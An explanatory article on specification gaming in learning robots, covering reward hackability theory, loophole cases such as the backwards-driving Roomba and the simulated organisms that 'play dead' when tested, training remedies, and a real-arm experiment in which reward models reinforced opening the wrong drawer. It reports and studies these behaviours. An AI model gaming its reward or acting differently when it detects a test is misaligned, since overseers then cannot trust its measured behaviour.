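# Specification gaming in physical robots and how safety certification tries to detect it

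## What does it mean for a robot to game its specification?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). When the objective is a numerical reward, researchers also call it reward hacking. It occurs in game-playing programs, simulated creatures and physical robots. In one well-known robot example, a hobbyist who posts online as Custard Smingleigh connected a neural network to an iRobot Roomba vacuum cleaner, hoping it would learn to get around without bumping into things. The hobbyist rewarded speed and penalised contacts on the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards because it has no bumper at the rear.

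That is one person's report of their own project. The AI researcher Victoria Krakovna's list of such cases, *Specification Gaming Examples*, reproduces the post but points to no data, video or paper behind it. The mechanism is plausible, though. Jones (2020), who co-invented the original Roomba, explains in *Don't Fear the Robot* how that robot, which did no learning, detected obstacles. A collision closed one or both of two switches on the front bumper, and the robot then turned away from that side. A knock on the back would close neither switch. There is also a similar published case. Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learning algorithm on board a Lego robot. According to Krakovna's list, the robot earned reward for staying on a track and learned to back up along a straight stretch instead of following the track round a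 curve. It had no reverse command, so it moved backwards by alternating left and right turns.

A specification is any explicit statement of what a robot should do, such as a reward, a written requirement, or the pass criterion of a test. A policy is the learned rule that turns the robot's observations into actions. A reward is a number computed from what happens at each moment, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the total. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome somebody wants. The hobbyist cared about collisions but used switch closures as the proxy in the reward.

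*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) draws the same distinctions using a robot that moves a mug. The "ideal specification" is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach its new place within a certain time with nothing broken. The "design specification" is the formula the designer writes down, such as a penalty for slowness and for a wrong final position, plus an incentive to keep away from other objects. The "revealed specification" is what the robot then does. For the Roomba, the three specifications are "avoid hitting things", "avoid closing the front switches" and "drive backwards".

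The hobbyist gave no figures, so the ones in this table are invented. Suppose the reward per second is the speed in metres per second minus 5 for every registered contact. The true objective is the same, except that it also counts contacts the sensors miss.

| | Careful forward driving | Reversing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Real contacts per second | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Registered contacts per second | 0.01 | 0 |
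| Proxy score (speed − 5 × registered contacts) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| True value (speed − 5 × real contacts) | 0.10 | −0.20 |

Training uses only the proxy score, and reversing scores three times as high as careful driving. Training therefore pushes the policy towards reversing, even though the robot then hits the furniture every ten seconds and careful driving is better under the true objective.

### Hackable rewards

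Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built a formal definition on that reversal of order. Write J(π) for the value of a policy π, meaning the total reward one should expect from running it, with rewards further in the future weighted down by a factor γ per time step. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

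J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If the set contains no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable. Let R₁ be the Roomba's proxy and R₂ the true objective, with π as careful driving and π′ as reversing. If the rates in the table hold steady and a time step lasts one second, each J is the per-second score divided by 1 − γ, so J ranks the policies in the same order as the per-second scores. Reversing scores higher than careful driving on the proxy (0.30 versus 0.10) but lower on the true objective (−0.20 versus 0.10), so the two rewards are hackable.

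Leaving something out of a reward does not always have this effect. Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen for an owner who values each room at 1. A reward that counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms earns more reward than another while being worth less to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic (worth 1) than for cleaning both other rooms (worth 2). Whether a reward is hackable also depends on how much the owner values each room. A reward of 1 per room is unhackable when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning the attic and bedroom then earns more reward than cleaning the kitchen but is worth less to the owner.

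That robot has only eight policies to choose from, but Skalse and colleagues' main result covers all stochastic policies, which may pick actions at random with any probabilities. Over that set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if at least one of them gives every policy the same value. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second case.) Any proxy that is at all useful and ranks policies differently from the true reward is therefore hackable.

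The argument is short if a policy may depend on the past, because a robot can then toss a coin at the start of a run and stick with the result. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Consider a mixture that plays the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's value rises from the minimum to the maximum under each reward. Any other policy π therefore has the same value as the mixture at some λ = α under one reward and at some λ = β under the other. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would have a higher value than π under one reward and a lower value under the other, which would make the pair hackable. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike. The proof is harder for policies that depend only on the current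 state, and it uses the fact that a policy's value is linear in how often it visits each combination of state and action.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Assuming finitely many states is an idealisation, because a real robot moves through continuous positions. The set of policies must also contain at least one policy for which every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not avoid the theorem, because those sets also meet this condition.

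For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. In a post that summarises the original paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse doubts that this exception helps much in practice. The proof's proxy is essentially the true reward slightly perturbed, so a designer would already need to know the true reward.

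The definition's main practical weakness is its strictness. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value. Such behaviour needs no safeguard, and Skalse and colleagues remark that a dishwashing agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning its job. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which also calls the definition strict, applies it to only the policy that is optimal for the proxy and a reference policy. This is close to asking what a robot's owner would want to know, which is whether the trained machine is worse than the one it replaces.

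Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and the theorem gives no probability that a particular robot will misbehave. But it does mean that a designer cannot show, from the form of a simplified reward alone, that the reward is safe to optimise without limit. They advise treating learned rewards as a means of obtaining a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deployment.

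### What does not count as gaming

Introducing her list in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna admitted that the category is somewhat vague, but she meant it to cover clear hacks, not merely poor solutions. If a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck under the sofa, it leaves the floor dirty and collects little reward. The designer can see this incompetence in the low score, whereas a robot that games its specification scores well.

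A robot can also fail when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, an expert bot led the way, and the agent earned reward only for correct visits. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept receiving negative rewards, even though its observations included the reward. It had learned to follow its partner, which in training meant visiting the spheres in the right order. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They class this as a failure of capability because the agent no longer behaved competently.

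*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces gaming to a wrong specification, and goal misgeneralisation to a specification that leaves several goals open because they all fit the training data. In clear cases, scoring the bad behaviour with the original reward distinguishes the two. The reversing Roomba gets a high score, while the agent that follows the wrong bot gets a negative one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that real failures may combine both problems, since a designer can write an imperfect objective and the policy can then also generalise badly.

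An unexpected solution may also be welcome. In a Lego task, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place both examples on one spectrum, according to how well the specification matched the intention, and concede that they have no objective way to separate gaming from welcome solutions.

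Under the invented numbers for the Roomba, a reversing robot that hit something only once in fifty seconds would have a true value of 0.30 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.20, which is better than careful forward driving. The break-even point is one knock every 25 seconds. The reversing robot earns the same proxy score of 0.30 on either side of that point, so whether it is gaming or being ingenious depends on how often it hits things, which the reward doesn't measure.

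### The reward, the safety requirement and the approval test

A robot that goes on sale has to satisfy safety requirements as well as its training reward. Safety engineers start from hazards, which are potential sources of harm such as a moving arm or a falling robot. They assess risk by combining how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. To reduce the risk, they use safety functions, which are parts of the control system, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Standards grade these functions by how often they may fail dangerously.

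In conformity assessment, a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets the rules that apply to it. In certification, an outside body examines the evidence and issues a certificate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A certificate can be based on a list of requirements the product has met, but anyone writing a safety case must also argue that those requirements are enough for the stated use.

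This adds two targets for gaming to the training reward: the written safety requirement and the approval test.

When the specification is a reward, an optimiser does the gaming. This is the algorithm that adjusts the policy towards a higher score. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the algorithm, which worked as designed.

A written safety requirement can fail in the same way. Suppose one for the Roomba stated that if the bumper registers a contact, the motors shall stop within half a second. The reversing robot would comply, because its bumper never registers a contact. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, where a rule such as "if A then B" holds only because A never occurs. A more reliable bumper switch would not help, because the switch did not fail.

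An optimiser can find such a gap whenever it optimises for the requirement itself. Krakovna's list includes GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by trial and selection. It was given a sorting routine to fix and was judged on whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg made the routine always output an empty list, which counts as sorted. People find these gaps too. Rudner and Toner describe organisations whose leaders want staff to understand a topic and therefore require yearly training. The staff attend but mostly ignore it, and the organisation still meets its requirement. A robot maker would likewise meet a rule without serving its purpose if it fitted the required sensor where it would rarely register anything.

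The approval test is a procedure under particular conditions, such as a certain floor, obstacle and speed. The maker is the party most likely to game it, and can do so by tuning the robot to pass under those conditions while leaving its behaviour elsewhere unchanged. A selection process can produce the same result without a human tuner. In another case on Krakovna's list, a researcher wanted to limit how fast digital organisms (small self-copying programs) replicated. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The population evolved to recognise the test environment and "play dead" there, then replicated quickly outside it. He randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to detect. The organisms then evolved to perform replication-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some of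 them passed the test.

A robot can game its specification without anyone intending to cheat. Shah and colleagues say that their account of a misgeneralised goal requires no inner representation of the goal and no "desire" to pursue it, and the same holds for a gamed reward. Jones reports that people who tell him what a Roomba is thinking invariably imagine intentions and intricate plans, but the original machine drove forward until a switch closed and then turned. A regulator will care whether a company meant to deceive. But an engineer who repairs each failure on the test course until none remain may fit the robot to the course in good faith, and the pass is then just as weak a guide to how the robot will behave in somebody's kitchen as it would be if the engineer had meant to cheat.

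## How does gaming arise when a robot learns?

Many robot arms now run on a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Developers usually train a large network on images, text and recordings from many kinds of robot, then fine-tune it on demonstrations, in which a person operates the robot through a task and the network learns to reproduce the person's actions. This copying involves no reward, so training has no score to inflate yet. But demonstrations are expensive to collect, and a policy that only copies them often fails on tasks it has not seen. Some developers therefore add reinforcement learning and let the robot practise the task.

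In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model called OpenVLA-OFT on 1,000 demonstrations for each of 12 simulated two-armed tasks, then had it practise in 1,000 simulated scenes per task. Practice raised the average success rate from 38.3% to 68.8%. On four tasks with two real arms, policies trained only in simulation succeeded in 38.5% of trials, compared with 17.5% before the practice. Other methods have the model practise on the real robot. ConRFT, described in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), alternates this reinforcement learning with further imitation.

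In Li and colleagues' method, the policy attempts the same scene eight times. Each attempt earns a reward R of 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each attempt:

A = (R − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards).

Training raises the probability of the actions in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. If three of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.3 and each failure about −0.8. The calculation uses only whether the robot succeeded, not how. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing, which is why demonstrations have to come first. When Li and colleagues skipped demonstrations on five tasks, the success rate was 0% both before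 and after reinforcement learning.

A reward can also include credit for progress. Li and colleagues write the general form as

r = α·I + (1 − α)·Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where I is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, each φᵢ measures something like the distance to the goal, the wᵢ are weights, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Their own method uses only the success term. An engineer can write such a formula by hand, or a language model can write it as code. A developer can also replace it with a reward model, which is a trained network that scores the robot's behaviour, usually from video and an instruction.

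### Loopholes in rewards and stopping rules

Engineers add progress terms because robots rarely succeed by accident, so a reward for success alone gives them little to learn from. But a progress term may reward motion that doesn't bring the robot closer to success. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases from machine learning, retells a famous case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent's reward was the game score, which included points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

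A designer can write progress terms in a way that rules out this kind of circling. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a result that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. The designer gives every state s a potential φ(s), such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds a bonus of γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward when the robot moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. When the discounted bonuses are summed over T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and leave γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀). As T grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, so every policy that starts in the same state gets the same total bonus, whether it circles or not. The bonus therefore can't change which policy is best, and it can't fix a loophole in the underlying reward.

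Part of a specification may be outside the reward formula. In a standard simulated task, a humanoid has to move forward as fast as possible, and the trial ends if its torso drops below a certain height. Engineers include this rule mainly for efficiency, because it saves computing time and stops the thrashing after a fall from obscuring the credit due to the good steps before it. Batra and colleagues, whose account Dharna and colleagues published, removed the rule in 2024 to see what would happen. Their algorithm searched for as many different gaits as possible and sorted them by the fraction of time each foot spent on the ground. They had assumed that a fraction of zero was impossible. Without the height rule, the humanoid fell over immediately and learned to move along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly ever touching the ground.

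Batra and colleagues wanted unusual gaits, so this was a discovery for them, but a company that wanted a walking robot would call it gaming. The height rule had been enforcing the requirement that the robot stay upright, which nobody had written into the reward. An engineer who relaxes such a rule to speed up training, or to let a robot practise getting up, could remove that requirement without noticing.

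Language models that write rewards face the same difficulty, and the gap between simulation and hardware adds to it. A simulated motor may not overheat or strip its gears, so a reward for speed alone may favour violent motions that would damage a real machine. *DrEureka* (2024) describes a system in which a language model writes the reward and chooses how widely to vary the simulator's physics during training. The system produces what its developers call safety-regularised rewards, which cover safe motion as well as the task. When the developers removed the system's components one by one, they found that it needed all of them to produce effective rewards of this kind. On real terrain, a four-legged robot trained this way moved 34% faster and travelled 20% farther than one trained with a human-designed reward and human-chosen physics settings. Because the language model supplied both, the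 comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the reward. Speed and distance also do not measure how often a language model's rewards would encourage gaming if nobody asked for safe motion.

### A judge with a limited view

Some goals are easier to recognise than to write down. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained simulated agents without a written reward. From time to time, a person watched two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the one that looked closer to the goal. Their system inferred a reward from these choices and trained the agent to maximise it.

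One task was to grasp an object with a claw. The person watched from a single camera angle, from which a claw in front of the object looked much like a claw around it. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object and never learned to grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people estimate depth.

Some of the agent's early motions happened to put the claw in front of the object, the person preferred those clips, and training made such motions more common. Like the Roomba, the agent needed no plan to deceive. The depth cues removed one ambiguity in the picture, but a claw that touches an object without gripping it firmly would create another. A judge might notice the weak grip only if the robot had to lift the object and hold it for a while.

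Developers now often use a vision-language model to score a robot's attempts, since it can score far more of them than a person can. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment that trained an agent on a nut-assembly task using only such a model's scores. The scores rose throughout training, but the agent never completed the task. The model often marked attempts as successful too early, and training reinforced whatever the agent had been doing at that moment. *CriticHack* (2026) also tests visual rewards by optimising robot policies against them.

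### Errors in simulated physics

An agent can exploit the world it trains in even when its reward is sound and its judge is reliable. Baker and colleagues (2020) had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes, ramps and walls, rewarding the hiders for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them. In early versions the arena had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the arena and added a penalty for leaving it.

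The agents then developed a series of strategies of the kind the researchers had hoped for. Hiders barricaded themselves in with boxes, and seekers used ramps to climb over the walls. Later the seekers learned to jump onto a box and ride it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator moved each agent by applying a force directly to its body, whether or not it was touching the ground. On a real floor, someone standing on a crate can't slide it along without pushing against something else. The hiders found a different error in the simulator. If they pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at a particular angle, it went through the wall, and the seekers could no longer use it.

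A robot that learned box surfing in simulation would fail immediately on a real floor, so such a large simulation error is more likely to waste training time than to hurt anyone. Engineers worry more about small errors. If simulated rubber grips slightly too well, a policy may learn a hold that works on most real cups but fails on wet ones. Training on hardware doesn't entirely prevent gaming, because a robot's physical surroundings can also be exploited. In one case, an evolved circuit that was supposed to generate a steady signal instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers.

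### Learned models of the world

A policy can practise inside the predictions of a network trained to predict what will happen next, instead of in a hand-written simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber did this in 2018 with a task from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. One network compressed each frame into a short code, and a second predicted the next code from the current one and the player's action. They then trained a small controller entirely within these predictions.

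In some of Ha and Schmidhuber's early runs, the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters from ever firing. Even when a fireball had begun to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. Movement doesn't have these effects in the real game. The predicting network had learned from a limited sample of play, and its predictions were wrong for situations far from that sample. The controller could also read the network's internal state, which they compare to having access to a game engine's memory and not only to the screen. This made it easier to find movements that disrupted the predictions.

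Robot researchers now train vision-language-action models inside learned video models, because practice on real arms is slow and a video model can generate as much practice as computing power allows. *WoVR* (2026) explains why gaming returns in this setting. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, the robot's actions drift away from those in the video model's training data, and the model's predictions become less reliable in the situations the policy now encounters. WoVR therefore keeps retraining the video model on the current policy's behaviour.

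*HaWMPO* (2026) uses a second network to estimate how far each imagined attempt is hallucinated, and gives unreliable attempts less weight in training. This improved results on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household-style manipulation tasks. The estimator learned from three hand-designed warning signs: mismatched visual features, inconsistent depth, and motion that strays from the expected path. *HaWMPO* acknowledges that these may miss other kinds of hallucination. For example, if the gripper misses a drawer handle by a centimetre but the imagined drawer still opens smoothly, the attempt might show none of these signs, and the policy would then get full credit for a failed attempt.

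### Checks on the end state only

In one of Li and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot had to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it over and set it down. After reinforcement learning, the robot pushed the can across the table instead. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", short for push-driven shortcut, and also saw it in other tasks that involved placing one object beside another.

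The advantage formula gives a successful push the same credit as a successful grasp, so if pushes fail less often, training gradually replaces grasps with pushes. Li and colleagues had also removed the usual penalty for straying from the policy's starting behaviour, partly because it might limit exploration. That penalty would have favoured the familiar grasp.

Li and colleagues present pushcut as a welcome and more efficient solution. If the owner only wants the can beside the pot, they are right, and the robot hasn't gamed anything. But pushing could be gaming if the owner also cares about something that grasping protects. Pushing may tip over an open can, scratch the table with a heavy one, or knock a glass onto the floor, and the reward would still be 1 as long as the can arrived. The demonstrations all showed a grasp, which could count as part of the specification, but people may grasp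 a can simply out of habit.

Pushcut, as reported, seems to be an unexpected method rather than gaming, because the task doesn't state a purpose that pushing would defeat. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate on the can task from 28.1% to 61.2%, but that rate counts pushes and grasps alike, so it shows little about how the robot moved the can. Li and colleagues also didn't include the can task among the four they tried on real arms, so it isn't known whether the push works on a real table. An engineer who wanted to forbid pushing could add a reward for lifting the can, but the robot might then lift it and hold it in the air. A simple check on the end state avoids this kind of loophole.

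### Do stronger optimisers game more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of how agents of different capability respond to flawed rewards. They built nine flawed rewards across four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability, mostly by changing the size of their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Five of the nine rewards led to a drop in the true reward, and in four of those five, the drop came suddenly at some threshold of size.

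In one traffic simulation, the true objective was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge from a ramp onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

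Pan and colleagues also found cases in which greater capability did no harm. In the Atari game, they rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true objective. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. A stronger optimiser makes things worse only when it can find behaviour that raises the proxy reward but lowers the true objective.

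The newer evidence comes from language models and is mixed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of the same model with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that reports these figures, treats them as suggestive for one model family and draws no general conclusion about scale. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking in one coding environment appeared only above a certain model size, and only in models that had also learned to predict what the evaluator would accept. However, *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, although even the strongest still had some gap. It attributes the smaller gap to stronger models being better at working out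 what the tests are for.

Much of the disagreement between these experiments may arise because they vary different things. R1-Zero had been optimised against a reward more than its sibling had, while SpecBench compared models by general ability, which also helps a model understand the task. A robot maker who trains the same policy for longer increases the optimisation. Pan and colleagues tested the effect of longer training in the Atari game, using a reward that penalised jerky movement too lightly. The true reward at first rose with the proxy, then fell as training continued. None of these experiments involved a physical robot, so applying their results to one is an extrapolation. Still, they give a maker good reason to repeat checks late in training, even if the policy passed them earlier.

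### Two remedies during training

Osei tried to remove gaming by penalizing it. A simulated cleaning robot worked on a grid of 25 cells, four of which were dirty. It could vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, one load at a time, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward counted the cells that didn't look dirty, and the true reward counted deliveries to the bin. An agent trained only on the proxy covered two dirty cells and delivered nothing. Osei then added a penalty for each use of the rug and for any dirt the robot was still carrying when time ran out. The new agent never used the rug and delivered two of the four loads. Both agents finished with a proxy score of 23.

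The penalty has an elegant property in this world. Every dirty cell that stops looking dirty ends up covered, delivered or still on board, so over an episode

gain in proxy reward = true reward + number of penalised events.

If a designer could stop the robot after K penalised events, the true reward would be guaranteed to be at least the gain in proxy reward minus K. Osei proved this for a hard limit but ran the experiment with an ordinary penalty. The identity gives 3 = 2 + 1 for the second agent, so that agent finished the episode with one undelivered load on board, which is one of the two behaviours the penalty was meant to stop. Osei reports a gain of 2 for the first agent, but the grid starts with 20 clean-looking cells and that agent's final score was 23, which implies a gain of 3.

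It is also unclear how much the penalty achieved by itself. The second agent trained for 800 episodes, compared with 500 for the first, and Osei supplied demonstrations of honest cleaning that made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, a bug overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent's true performance fell back towards the first agent's. Both agents trained and ran on a single fixed layout. Above all, the penalty covers only exploits that the designer already knows about and can detect. In the grid, using the rug is a separate action that the software can count. A real robot could hide dirt in many ways, and a company with a sensor that recognised them all could have based the original reward on it.

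Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, describe a method that screens each new piece of experience (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) before the agent learns from it. It doesn't need a list of exploits. When the reward differs noticeably from what the agent's reward model predicted, the method trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. It then estimates how well each copy would do by the standards the agent has learned so far. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the agent discards that experience and starts a new episode.

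To see why this may help, suppose the agent's estimate Ĵ of a policy's value is always within ε of the true value J*. Write π⁺ for the copy that learned from the new experience and π⁰ for the other. If the method accepts the experience, then Ĵ(π⁺) ≥ Ĵ(π⁰), and so

J*(π⁺) ≥ Ĵ(π⁺) − ε ≥ Ĵ(π⁰) − ε ≥ J*(π⁰) − 2ε.

Accepting one piece of experience can therefore lower the true value by at most 2ε compared with rejecting it. The bound applies to each decision separately, so small losses could add up over thousands of decisions, and ε is not guaranteed to be small.

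Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds and three simulated control tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. A simulated arm could earn a one-off bonus of 50 by keeping still in a small region for 15 frames. A four-legged walker earned a bonus when it combined high speed with hard impacts, which imitated an overloaded motion sensor. The standard algorithms learned to collect these bonuses. With screening, agents performed about as well on the true objective as agents trained on the true reward, over ten runs per task.

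The method needs a starting set of experience free of gaming, because the agent's first standards come from it. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected this experience in versions of the task without the loophole, which requires knowing where the loophole is. For the control tasks, random movements were enough, but only because the researchers had made the bonuses hard to find by chance. The reversing Roomba would be harder, because a robot that moves at random will back into furniture within minutes and record no contact. Each check also requires two extra rounds of training and a set of trial runs, which the researchers mostly ran with the simulator's exact physics. A real robot would have to use a learned model of the world for those runs, and errors in that model could distort the screening, just as model errors distorted the Doom controller's training.

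## Has gaming been measured on real hardware?

At least one controlled experiment has measured specification gaming on real hardware. *CriticHack* (October 2026) trained policies in simulation against a learned reward, then ran them on a real arm. The trained policies opened the wrong drawer almost three times as often as the starting policy, even though the reward model looked accurate and the success rate rose. The other hardware evidence is older or less systematic, and includes an electronic circuit from 2002, a Roomba that drove in reverse, and warnings from engineers who train real robots on learned rewards.

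### The drawer experiment

The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers started with a diffusion policy, which produces each short burst of arm movement by refining random noise in several steps. After learning from demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of simulated trials. The researchers then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning, using 5,040 practice attempts per training run.

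In one group of runs, the reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots that Liang and colleagues published in 2026. Robometer received eight camera frames from each attempt and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and its estimate of the probability of success at the last frame was the reward. In the control group, the reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Both groups used the same starting policy, training algorithm and number of attempts.

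The researchers classified outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which Robometer had no access to. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. If the middle drawer stayed short of that mark and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further, the attempt was a wrong-object failure, meaning that the robot performed the instructed action on an object the instruction didn't name.

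Five training runs with Robometer as the reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points (95% interval ±3.4). They also raised wrong-object failures by 10.9 points (±3.6), from a starting rate of 14.1%. Five runs with the control reward raised success by 13.9 points (±4.4) and changed wrong-object failures by 1.6 points (±3.6), which is compatible with no change. Three more runs per reward gave a similar result. Over all eight pairs, training with Robometer produced 8.3 points (±3.3) more wrong-object failures than training with the control.

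A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, which rates attempts from 1 to 5, had much the same effect, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6. According to *CriticHack*, Liang and colleagues had already found that RoboReward gives such failures high scores and that these scores reinforce the wrong behaviour during training. *CriticHack* adds that Robometer has the same weakness and that a rising success rate can hide it.

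The researchers then tested the policies, without further training, on a Franka Research 3, a common laboratory arm, facing a full-scale copy of the simulated cabinet. In each of 120 rounds they ran the starting policy, a Robometer-trained policy and a control policy in random order, drawing on three training runs per reward. They had fixed the main comparison before the first trial. Success now meant opening the middle drawer at least 6 cm, and a wrong-object failure meant pulling the upper drawer more than 2 cm without succeeding.

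| Policy on the real arm (120 trials each) | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 13 (10.8%) | 10 (8.3%) |
| Trained against Robometer | 21 (17.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Trained on the simulator's completion signal | 24 (20.0%) | 12 (10.0%) |
| Trained on the repaired Robometer reward | 22 (18.3%) | 13 (10.8%) |

Wrong-object failures were 14.2 points more common with Robometer than with the control (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0). Every Robometer run had at least 9 such failures in its 40 trials, and no control run had more than 5. After Robometer training, the arm was more likely to open only the wrong drawer than to follow the instruction.

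The gain in success is less certain than the harm. Success rose 6.7 points for the Robometer policies, with an interval from −2.5 to 15.9, so the hardware trials alone don't establish that training against Robometer helped.

The policies had learned this behaviour in simulation, so the trials show that it carried over to a real machine, not that a robot learned to game a reward while practising on hardware. But the researchers also used Robometer to score the videos of the starting policy's real trials. Wrong-object failures averaged .59, successes .34 and other failures .01. These averages come from only 10 wrong-object failures and 13 successes, but they suggest that Robometer would have rewarded the wrong drawer on real images too.

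### Why the usual checks passed

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 robot verifiers, meaning anything that scores or passes a robot's behaviour. It finds that researchers validate a verifier in three ways: by its agreement with human labels, by the performance of a policy trained with it, and by its behaviour under reward hacking. *CriticHack* shows that a reward model can score well on measures of the first two kinds and fail on the third.

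Researchers often test whether a reward model distinguishes success from failure by computing the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 simulated attempts, but it was close to chance, at 0.539, when the researchers compared successes with wrong-object failures only.

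The overall figure hides this because wrong-object failures made up only 72 of the 424 failures. Most of the other 352 had made little progress, and Robometer ranked successes above them with an AUROC of .914. The overall score is the weighted average of the two:

(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been about .76. On a second drawer layout, with a different starting policy, it did tend to score wrong-object failures higher than successes (AUROC .372), yet its overall AUROC was .813.

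The researchers traced the problem to how Robometer processes the instruction. Its scores reflected that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer. When the researchers changed the instruction to "pick up the cup" and scored the same drawer videos again, every score fell sharply. When they changed it to "open the top drawer", Robometer still gave higher scores to videos in which the middle drawer opened.

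The other usual check is whether success improves during training, and in simulation it did. Tracking individual trials on the second layout shows how successes and wrong-object failures can rise together. Of the trials that had previously failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures across five training runs.

### Which failures grow

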